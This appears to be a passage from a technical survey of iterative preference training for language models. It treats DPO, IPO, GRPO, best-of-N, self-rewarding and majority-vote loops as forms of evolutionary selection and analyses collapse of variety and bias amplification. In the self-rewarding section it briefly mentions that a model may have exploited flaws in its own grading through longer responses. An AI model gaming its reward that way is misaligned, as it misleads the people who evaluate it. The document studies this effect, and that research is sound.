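The solution is proportional selection with fitness $e^{r/\beta}$, and $\beta$ sets the selection pressure. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, selection multiplies its odds against the other by 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

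DPO has the same optimum if the labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, in which response $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. Under this model, a response scoring 9 beats one scoring 2 about 99.9% of the time, but a response scoring 5.1 beats one scoring 5.0 only 52.5% of the time. The win rates therefore reflect the size of the reward gap, even though each label records only which response won. DPO adjusts the log ratios $h$ until the win rates they imply match the observed ones, which requires $\beta[h(y)-h(y')] = r(y)-r(y')$ for every pair. Solving for the policy gives $\pi^*$ again.

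Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO optimum does not depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons, as long as every response has some chance of appearing. They also proved that for any other preferences, the sampling distribution affects the result even with infinite data.

### DPO without a finite optimum

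Loops that use a reward model usually label the higher-scoring response as preferred every time, instead of drawing the label at random. *REBEL* (2024) describes iterative DPO this way, with a loss that uses only the sign of the reward difference. The paper's own method, also called REBEL, fits the log ratios to the size of the difference, which leads back to exponential weighting.

When one response always beats another, DPO has to match a win rate of 100%. This requires $\sigma(z)=1$, which no finite $z$ satisfies, so DPO can only approach it by pushing the losing response's probability toward zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this holds for every value of the penalty strength $\beta$. They tested it on three possible responses, with one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 gradient steps, DPO had converged on the top response at every $\beta$ they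 tried.

Small datasets can produce the same result by chance. If the true win rate is 80%, three comparisons will all favor the better response about half the time, and the observed win rate will then be 100%. Training also drives the probability of a response that has lost every comparison toward zero. In a loop that pairs the best of $K$ samples with the worst, many responses appear only once, as the loser.

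A separate reward model gives some protection in ordinary reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such models tend to underfit extreme preferences, so the reward gaps stay finite and the penalty still constrains the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise treats the learned reward function as a source of regularization that DPO lacks. A self-labeled loop with a reward model can still lose this protection, because labeling the higher-scored output as a certain win discards the finite gap between the scores.

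In practice, training stops long before any probability reaches zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. With deterministic labels, there is no finite optimum at which to enforce it.

### Rules based on rank and win rate

Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples selects responses through a tournament with $N$ contestants. If a fraction $F(y)$ of responses scores below $y$, and ties are negligible, one round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N F(y)^{N-1}$. With eight samples, the factor is close to 8 for the best responses and about 0.06 for a median response.

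Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for DPO's missing optimum, replaces the reward with a win rate. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn at random from the sampling distribution. If the higher score always wins, $w(y)$ is simply the response's percentile, with ties counted as half, and IPO is rank-based. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps do matter, but a large lead adds little once a response wins nearly every comparison.

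Because $w$ cannot exceed 1, the penalty remains effective. If two responses are equally common and one always wins, $w$ is 3/4 for the winner and 1/4 for the loser. The winner ends with 62% of the probability when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% when $\beta$ is 0.1, whereas DPO's limit is 100% in both cases.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains the same behavior from the loss, which has a target difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log ratios for every pair, regardless of the reward gap. With three ranked and equally common responses, the pairs cannot all meet this target, because the difference between first and third must equal the sum of the other two differences. The least-squares compromise is $1/(3\beta)$ between neighbors and $2/(3\beta)$ between first and third, the same differences that the win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 imply.

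The choice between rewards and win rates can change which response ranks first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues constructed an example of four responses with inconsistent preferences among them. One response beat a single rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. Another beat all three of its rivals 75% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO favored the first response and IPO the second. DPO uses the log odds of winning, which are 4.6 for a 99% win rate and 1.1 for 75%, so one near-certain win can outweigh several ordinary losses. Proportional selection has a similar problem with outliers.

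Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, falls between the two families. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the rewards or doubling them doesn't change the result. Unlike ranking, GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. For example, rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. If the second reward rises to 0.999, the top two become 0.71 and 0.70, so training treats those two responses almost identically.

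GRPO nevertheless shares two properties with ranking. First, no standardized reward in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so even an overrated response in a group of eight gets at most 2.65. Second, the selection pressure doesn't fade as the responses become similar, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks along with the gaps between them. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the standardized values are always 1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) accordingly derives different conditions for a stable policy with groups of two and with very large groups.

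| Training rule | Effect on a response's probability | Closest selection scheme |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning, or DPO with Bradley–Terry labels | Multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ | Proportional, with exponential fitness |
| DPO when the higher score always wins | No finite optimum | Rank-based, with pressure set by when training stops |
| Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ | Multiplied by $N F^{N-1}$ | Tournament of $N$ |
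| IPO when the higher score always wins | Multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{F/\beta}$ | Ranking, with exponential weights |
| GRPO | Updates in proportion to the standardized reward | Proportional in shape, with the scale removed |

### Repeated choice among K samples

Some image services show a user several candidate images, and the one the user picks may end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this loop in detail for a fixed reward $r$. In round $t$, the current model $p_t$ generates $K$ samples, and the user picks sample $x_k$ with probability $e^{r(x_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to $K$. The next model trains only on the picked samples, without access to the losing samples or the reward.

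With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, one round gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u}{u + U}\right],$$

where $u$ is the value of $e^r$ for sample $x$, and $U$ is the total of $e^r$ over $K-1$ rivals drawn at random from $p_t$. The factor $H_t$ is always below $K$, because the fraction is always below 1. When reward gaps are large, the best sample nearly always wins and the rule becomes a tournament of size $K$.

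When $K$ is large, the sum over rivals is close to its average, so the factor approaches $e^{r(x)}/\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]$ and the rule becomes proportional selection with exponential fitness. Suppose a very rare sample has a value of $e^r$ ten times that of every other sample. One round multiplies its probability by 1.8 if $K$ is 2, by 3.1 if $K$ is 4 and by 8.5 if $K$ is 50; the limit is 10. A small $K$ therefore weakens selection, as Ferbach and colleagues note.

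In the large-$K$ limit, $t$ rounds produce $p_t \propto p_0\,e^{t r}$. This is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the initial model and coefficient $\beta = 1/t$, although the training loop itself includes no penalty. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, whereas one round corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

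For any $K$, the expected value of $e^r$ rises each round by an amount that depends on its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the initial model can achieve, which the proof assumes is finite. The bound follows from comparing the average selected sample with the average of all $K$ samples. The difference between these averages is a sum of squared differences between pairs of samples, divided by a total that cannot exceed $K e^{r_*}$. Ordinary proportional selection raises mean fitness by exactly the variance divided by the mean, so the bound is a slightly weaker version of the same law.

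Since the mean of $e^r$ cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, its gains over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances therefore also have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero. If the initial model gives positive probability to the set of samples with the highest reward, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to that set.

Training can converge to more than one response, because samples with equal rewards have equal factors and so keep their original proportions relative to each other. A judge that grades out of five creates many exact ties and could leave much variety among the top-graded responses, at least before drift. A reward model with continuous scores produces almost no ties, so any lead in reward eventually decides the outcome, though a small lead takes many rounds. In the large-$K$ limit, a lead of 0.01 takes about 460 rounds to change the odds by a factor of 100.

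### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied training on a mixture of picks and data from a fixed reference distribution:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,p_t H_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of picks in the training data, and the reference can be real data or the initial model. If the loop starts from the reference, expected $e^r$ stays above its initial value by at least a fixed amount proportional to the initial variance. When $\eta < 1/K$, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$ never exceeds $\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-K\eta}$.

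One round of selection can multiply a sample's probability by at most $K$, so if the share of picks in the data, $\eta$, is less than $1/K$, selection alone cannot keep increasing any sample's probability. If $K$ is 4 and a fifth of the data are picks, no sample can exceed four times its reference probability. The other four fifths come from the reference distribution, so every sample keeps at least 80% of its reference probability. There is a lower limit for any $\eta$ below 1, but it is weak when picks make up most of the data.

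Mixing in reference data protects variety by keeping the probability of every response, including bad ones, above a minimum. A KL penalty to a fixed reference limits how strongly the reward can reweight responses, but a response with a much lower reward than another can still become extremely rare.

### The test on CIFAR-10

To see what happens to a labeler's errors, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images. They selected 2,500 of these for retraining by simulating $K$-way choices, with rewards from a classifier that was right on 92% of test images.

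The first reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. The collapse confirms the theory but hardly counts as a bias, because the reward explicitly favored airplanes.

For the second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. The class proportions became more and more uneven over the rounds, even though this reward did not explicitly favor any class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and selection made those classes more common. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, rose at the same time, so someone who inspected images one by one could have missed the problem. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly uniform, and the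 average reward still rose before leveling off.

In the experiment, a quirk grew under a soft form of selection that uses the size of reward gaps, so quirks can grow without rank-based selection. But the generator makes images and trains only on winners, so the speed of the effect is weak evidence of how fast quirks would grow under DPO on text.

### Fixed and rolling references

In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, the reward's influence accumulates because each model starts from the previous one. With a KL penalty, it accumulates only if the reference moves. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) derives the result for a rolling reference. Each round multiplies the last policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $t$ rounds

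$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

With a fixed reference, the target in every round is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Exact training reaches it in the first round, and further rounds change nothing.

Suppose the best responses start with 1% of the probability and lead all others by a reward gap of $\beta$. With a rolling reference, their odds grow by a factor of at least 2.7 per round, so they hold more than half of the probability by the fifth round and more than 99% by the tenth. With a fixed reference, they rise to about 3% and stay there.

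The sharper policy also finds good responses more easily. If the loop draws eight samples per round for five rounds, the initial model has a 33% chance of producing at least one of the best responses. The formula in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* gives a chance above 99% when the loop updates the policy each round. Iteration therefore helps most when good responses are rare but not absent. It helps by concentrating the policy on those responses, which also reduces variety.

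*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses a different reward in each stage and shows by induction that the exponent becomes the sum of the stage rewards. In this sum, independent labeling errors partly cancel and grow only like $\sqrt t$ over $t$ rounds, while an error that is the same in every round grows like $t$, as fast as real quality does. More rounds therefore reduce the relative influence of independent errors but not of repeated ones. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns more broadly that errors from noisy preferences enter the next round's objective through the rolling reference and may grow there.

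These formulas assume an optimum, which DPO with deterministic labels lacks. The reference still matters, because DPO gives less weight to pairs where the model already favors the winner more than the reference does. Consider a toy model in which the same response always wins, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios. Each gradient step raises $z$ in proportion to $\sigma(-z)$. If one round takes $z$ from 0 to 2.2, five rounds with a fixed reference take it to only 3.9. A rolling reference resets $z$ to 0 each round, so the five gains add up to 10.9. A fixed reference therefore greatly slows the growth of the gap between the two responses but does not stop it.

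Chen and colleagues analyzed a reference proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, which is fixed when $\alpha$ is 0, rolling when $\alpha$ is 1, and a mix of the two for values in between. With a fixed reward and exponential weighting, the exponent approaches $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its one-round value over repeated rounds. This limit is twice the one-round value when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and ten times when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

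Chen and colleagues proved similar results for IPO, where the win rates change as the policy changes. They assumed that responses have a consistent order and that preferences are at least as strong between responses farther apart in that order. The policy's entropy falls to zero when the reference is fully rolling. If the fixed reference has any weight, every response keeps some probability, but the limit can still be very concentrated when $\alpha$ is close to 1 or the penalty is weak. Their analysis of DPO gave qualitatively similar results.

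The equations were checked numerically, without training a language model, on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt. On 4,924 sets of responses with a consistent order, raising either $\alpha$ or the strength of the updates drove the final entropy close to zero. In actual training runs, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports that two planted traits did not grow when each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, as would be expected with a fixed starting point.

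Repeated training can also make a policy oscillate instead of collapsing. A labeler that compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single reward score cannot express. Chen and colleagues proved that with three such responses, a fully rolling reference and samples from the current policy, the policy does not settle at the even split. Its probabilities keep oscillating as each response gains on the one it beats. A fixed labeler can thus favor different responses at different times because the competing responses have changed.

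### A Gaussian example

The difference between exponential weighting and tournaments is easiest to see when rewards follow a normal distribution. Suppose the rewards of the policy's responses have mean $m$ and variance $v$. Multiplying the density by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2v} + \frac{r}{\beta}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(r-m-v/\beta)^2}{2v}\right).$$

The result is again a normal distribution, with a mean of $m+v/\beta$ and the same variance. With a rolling reference, the mean reward rises by $v/\beta$ every round while the variance stays constant.

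In binary tournaments on the same rewards, the winners' mean is 0.56 standard deviations higher and their variance is $1-1/\pi$, or 68%, of the original. If the next policy is a normal distribution fitted to the winners, the variance falls by the same proportion each round and is about 15% of the original after five. The mean also rises less each round, so its total rise cannot exceed about 3.2 of the original standard deviations, even with unlimited rounds.

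Refitting causes part of this loss. Without it, five rounds of binary tournaments are equivalent to one tournament of 32, which leaves about a quarter of the variance.

The variance stays constant under exponential weighting only if rewards have an unbounded upper tail, so that there is always a better response to move toward. Bounded rewards have no such tail, so the variance does not stay constant. The table compares five rounds on normal rewards with five on rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The strength of the exponential rule is set so that its first-round gain is about equal to a binary tournament's.

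| Rule | Initial rewards | Rise in mean, in original standard deviations | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | Normal | 2.8 | 100% |
| Binary tournaments, refitted each round | Normal | 2.0 | 15% |
| Exponential weighting | Even, from 0 to 1 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Binary tournaments, no refitting | Even, from 0 to 1 | 1.6 | 1% |

With bounded rewards, both rules eliminate most of the variance. Exponential weighting retains more but also improves the mean less, so some of its apparent advantage comes from weaker selection in the later rounds.

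Finite samples also weaken the first result. If $\beta$ is a third of the standard deviation, exponential weighting should center the new policy three standard deviations above the old mean. But eight samples include a response that good only about 1% of the time, and the best of eight averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The weights then fall largely on the best sample, so exponential weighting behaves much like best-of-eight.

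The variance in this example is the variance of the rewards, not of the responses' wording or content. Two responses with the same reward can be completely different, so the variance in reward can fall to zero while many kinds of answer remain.

Switching to a selection rule that protects diversity may do nothing to stop a quirk, such as a drift toward longer outputs. Suppose length and reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Every rise in average reward then brings half as large a rise in average length, each measured in its own original standard deviations. After five rounds, average length has risen by 1.4 standard deviations under exponential weighting and by 1.0 under refitted tournaments. Length rises more under exponential weighting because that rule preserves all the variance in reward, so it never runs out of variation to select on.

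### Preference collapse

Training on a fixed reward can erase minority preferences even when the reward represents them perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. In their example, 51% of people prefer the first of two responses to a question of taste. An accurate reward model gives that response a slightly higher score, and a model trained to maximize that reward without a penalty will produce the first response every time.

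A KL penalty prevents this but brings in the preferences of the reference model. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares that an accurate reward implies for the two responses, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be their shares under the reference. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's share for the first response is

$$\frac{s_1 q_1}{s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2}.$$

The result matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response, but the reference model gives it just 10%. The trained model then gives it only 21%. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can raise it above zero. Xiao and colleagues also proved that replacing the KL divergence with other common divergences doesn't solve the problem.

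In evolutionary terms, the reference sets the initial frequencies and the reward sets the fitness. Fitness determines how the frequencies change, but for the result to match people's preferences, those preferences would have to determine the final frequencies. With a rolling reference, training fails to match them even when it starts from an equal split. The first round produces the correct split of 70 to 30, but each later round multiplies the odds by the same factor again, and after five rounds the split is about 99 to 1. In the 51-to-49 case, the first response has 60% after ten rounds and 98% after a hundred.

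To measure how uneven real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from one based on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and compared the responses' probabilities. The first response's share of their combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect response length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Much of the imbalance may therefore be between individual texts rather than between the opinions they express. Many wordings can express the same opinion, and the formula for two texts doesn't add up the probabilities of those wordings.

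Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, regardless of the reference model. Applied directly, the method failed on OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, because most possible texts are nonsense to which the reward model still assigns some value. The trained model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty.

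A second version applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, but the remaining mismatch was still substantial. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for prompts without a single correct answer, because there is no reason to preserve the proportion of wrong answers people give to a math problem.

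## Models and tests of loops in which the model supplies its own labels

With a fixed reward, ideal selection preserves the ratio between two equally good answers. The ratio can change when a response is scored by how often other samples agree with it. Suppose a model gives one answer to a math problem 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, and each answer's fitness is the probability that a second sample matches it. The more common answer has higher fitness, whether or not it is correct, and its fitness rises further as its share grows.

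Under proportional selection, each round squares the ratio between the two shares. The leading answer's share rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8% in five rounds. If the fitness values had stayed at 0.55 and 0.45, it would have reached only 77%. Proportional selection normally weakens as a population converges, but here it gets stronger because the gap in fitness widens with the gap in shares.

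### Sharpening

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop in which the reward for a response is its log probability under the current policy. With a KL penalty and a rolling reference, an ideal round multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so this reward gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, as in the example above, but the reward now applies to whole texts instead of final answers.

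That difference can change which answer training favors. Suppose one answer has 60% of the probability, spread evenly over 600 wordings, and another has 10%, spread evenly over 10 wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.1% for the first answer and 1% for the second. After one round of squaring, the second answer has more total probability than the first, although agreement on final answers would have favored the first by six to one. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, so this reward favors short responses, whereas model judges often favor long ones.

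*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) treats self-improvement as sharpening, which means concentrating a model on the responses that its own score ranks highest. The paper proves that algorithms that learn only by sampling and evaluating responses need more samples as a coverage coefficient grows. This coefficient is large when the model rarely produces its highest-scoring responses.

The researchers are fairly optimistic about this limit, because experiments with repeated sampling suggest that language models often have good coverage of desirable responses. Sharpening can then make a model reliably produce a good response that it used to produce only occasionally. But success in the theory is defined by the model's own score, so the theory guarantees better responses only to the extent that this score reflects quality.

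### Agreement as selection with mutation

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the same problems it has to answer. For each problem, it samples a group of answers and rewards those that match the majority. Hwang and Hwang (2026) study how much exploration such training needs in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They use "exploration" to mean any term that keeps the policy spread over many answers.

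Their simplest model has one problem with $n$ possible answers. The reward for answer $i$ is its current probability $p_i$, the chance that another sample agrees. An extra term in the loss, with coefficient $c$, pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution. Under natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that adjusts for how parameters map to probabilities, the policy follows

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S) + c\left(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\right), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

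The first term is selection: an answer gains probability if its fitness $p_i$ exceeds the mean fitness $S$. The second term acts as mutation, since it moves probability from common answers to rare ones at a rate $c$. Hwang and Hwang point out that Hofbauer studied this selection–mutation equation in 1985. They also prove that ordinary policy gradient, though it follows a different path, has the same equilibria with the same stability.

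Near the uniform policy, selection makes a small lead grow at a rate of $1/n$ and mutation makes it shrink at a rate of $c$. The uniform policy is therefore stable only if $c > 1/n$. For a policy in which one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

The right-hand side peaks at $M = 1/2$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. Above that value of $c$, no policy with a leading answer can persist. These two boundaries separate three regimes:

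- If $c < 1/n$, only policies with one dominant answer are stable.
- If $c$ is between $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, both kinds of policy are stable, and the starting point decides the outcome.
- If $c > n/(4(n-1))$, every policy converges to the uniform distribution.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. The table gives the leading answer's final probability for three starting values, with the other nine answers equally likely at the start.

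| Exploration coefficient $c$ | Leader starts at 15% | Leader starts at 30% | Leader starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Preventing collapse therefore takes a smaller coefficient early in training. A coefficient of 0.15 is enough when the leader has 15% of the probability, but once the leader has half, the coefficient must exceed 0.278 to dislodge it.

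Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. They sampled groups of 16, for which the predicted boundaries are slightly lower, at 0.088 and 0.243. When they slowly raised $c$ from a collapsed start, the policy spread out again at 0.243, or one evaluation earlier, in all four runs. When they lowered $c$ from a broad start, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119. Over much of the range between the predicted boundaries, the model stayed in whichever state it was in, as the theory predicts.

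In the runs with falling $c$, every question collapsed onto the same letter. The theory does not predict this because it treats each question separately. But all 64 questions shared the model's parameters, so a preference for one letter could spread among them.

### Why the initial plurality survives

When exploration is too weak to prevent collapse, almost every starting policy converges to the answer it initially gave most often. If a wrong answer starts at 35% and the correct one at 30%, the policy converges to the wrong one.

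The proof uses symmetry. The agreement reward and the pull toward uniformity treat two answers differently only if their probabilities differ, so answers with equal probabilities would receive identical updates and stay equal from then on. A less probable answer can therefore never overtake the most probable one, because it would first have to tie with it. Strong exploration doesn't help the correct answer win either, because it leads to a policy that favors no answer. Correcting a wrong plurality requires a signal that can treat equally probable answers differently, such as a verifier that rejects some of them.

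The result holds for expected updates on a single problem. Sampling noise can reverse a narrow lead, and so can training on other problems, as in the held-out gains that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't prevent collapse in this model, although it resembles raising the mutation rate in some respects. Hwang and Hwang prove that if training computes probabilities at the sampling temperature, changing the temperature affects only how fast the policy collapses. In one simulated case, near-complete collapse took 950 steps at a temperature of 1 and 100 steps at 2. Temperature flattens only the sampling distribution, and the logits can grow to compensate, whereas mutation in the equation pulls the policy itself back toward uniformity.

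### Majority votes and rare-answer bonuses

The agreement reward rises smoothly with an answer's share, but TTRL's majority vote gives 1 to the most common answer, however narrow its lead, and 0 to all others. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the majority vote raises the lower boundary from 0.088 to 0.363 and the upper one from 0.243 to 0.766, so preventing collapse takes three to four times as much exploration. This supports the general claim that selection by the order of the vote counts can be harsher than selection by their size. These majority-vote figures come from exact sums over policies with one leading answer and equally likely rivals. With groups of 64, the boundaries rise further, to 0.623 and 1.290, because a larger sample identifies a small lead more reliably.

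Another form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang give each sample a bonus of $-c_b \log(N/G)$, where $N$ of the group's $G$ samples share its answer. The appropriate value of $c_b$ depends on whether training adds the bonus before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose seven of eight samples agree. The majority reward is 1 for those seven and 0 for the eighth, but the eighth sample's bonus is larger by $c_b \log 7$, or $1.95\,c_b$. If training adds the bonus before the division, the rare answer gets the higher total reward when $c_b$ exceeds 0.514. The division then rescales the difference without changing its sign.

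If training adds the bonus after normalization, only the majority reward is divided by the standard deviation. For seven ones and a zero, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the reward gap grows from 1 to 3.02 while the bonus keeps its original size. The threshold rises to 1.55. With one dissenting answer among $G$ samples, the gap grows by a factor of $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 8 for 64 samples. Normalization therefore magnifies the majority's advantage most when disagreement is rare, which is also when rare answers are most at risk of being lost.

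That calculation applies to a policy that has almost collapsed. A smaller coefficient on the bonus is enough to keep a broad policy from collapsing, but it must still be two to three times as large after the division as before it. With free-form answers and groups of eight, the threshold after the division is 1.375.

### The MATH-500 test

Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems. They used the answer key to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them, but training used only the majority vote. Each step sampled eight solutions to each of 16 problems. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples that gave an answer gave the same one, and they excluded problems that were close to collapse at the start.

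After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed, depending on the run. When the bonus was applied before the division with a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed in any of six runs. Applying it after the division with the same coefficient left 62% to 77% collapsed. Hwang and Hwang varied the coefficient and found a threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, consistent with the predictions of 0.514 and 1.375.

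With the bonus, 71.0% of problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples (pass@32), compared with 56.1% without it. But the accuracy of a single sample (pass@1) rose only from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it. If the model always gave the answer that was most common initially, pass@1 would be about 50%, since that answer was right on half of these problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 without the bonus could therefore come from giving the same answers more consistently.

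The value of the extra variety depends on how the samples are used. When Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to choose the best of 32 solutions, training on majority votes lowered the share of problems answered correctly from 60.3% to 56.9% with the bonus and to 52.6% without it.

The experiment covers one model family and problems chosen to be difficult. It doesn't include a comparison with other remedies, such as the novelty reward in EVOL-RL. The thresholds were derived for on-policy reinforcement learning, so they don't transfer directly to DPO. Prasad and colleagues' voting loop still has the same basic feedback, because it favors common answers over rare ones.

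### The model as judge

Grading each response separately does not inherently favor common responses. The feedback is less direct because training changes both the judge and the responses.

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in January 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading to produce a first model. That model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times. They then trained it with DPO on 3,964 of the resulting preference pairs to produce a second model, whose own responses and grades supplied 6,942 pairs for training a third.

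On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Average response length also rose, from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. The researchers acknowledged that longer responses may have contributed to the higher win rates and left open whether the model was exploiting flaws in its own grading. Their blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favored the later models. But accuracy on grade-school math fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third models.

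The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs after the first stage to 80.4% after the second and 81.7% after the third, although no later stage added new grading examples. This is evidence that a self-judging loop need not entrench its initial errors. But the test used a fixed set of human-written responses, so it could not show whether the judge overrated the longer responses that the model had begun to write.

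Responses don't have to get longer when a model labels its own outputs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a self-rewarding baseline with length control. Over four rounds, the baseline's length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.9% to 35.5% while average response length stayed close to 2,000 characters.

Gains can also reverse in later rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compares a model judge with a method that scores each response by the model's own DPO log ratio. Length-adjusted win rates fell in the third round with both methods. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round partly caused the decline. If so, the decline reflects limited training data as much as self-labeling.

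### When winners and losers converge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, propose that the loop weakens its own training signal. They ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to score the training pairs. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more alike.

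Their explanation starts from the DPO gradient for one pair,

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is always between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues bound the size of the bracket by a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. As the representations converge, the bracket shrinks toward zero and the update fades.

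The claim is clearly right in the extreme case, because the gradients of two identical texts cancel exactly. The general proof is less secure, because it treats text as a continuous variable that corresponds one-to-one to internal representations, and its constant can differ from pair to pair. Training also did not stall in the paper's own baseline, whose AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds.

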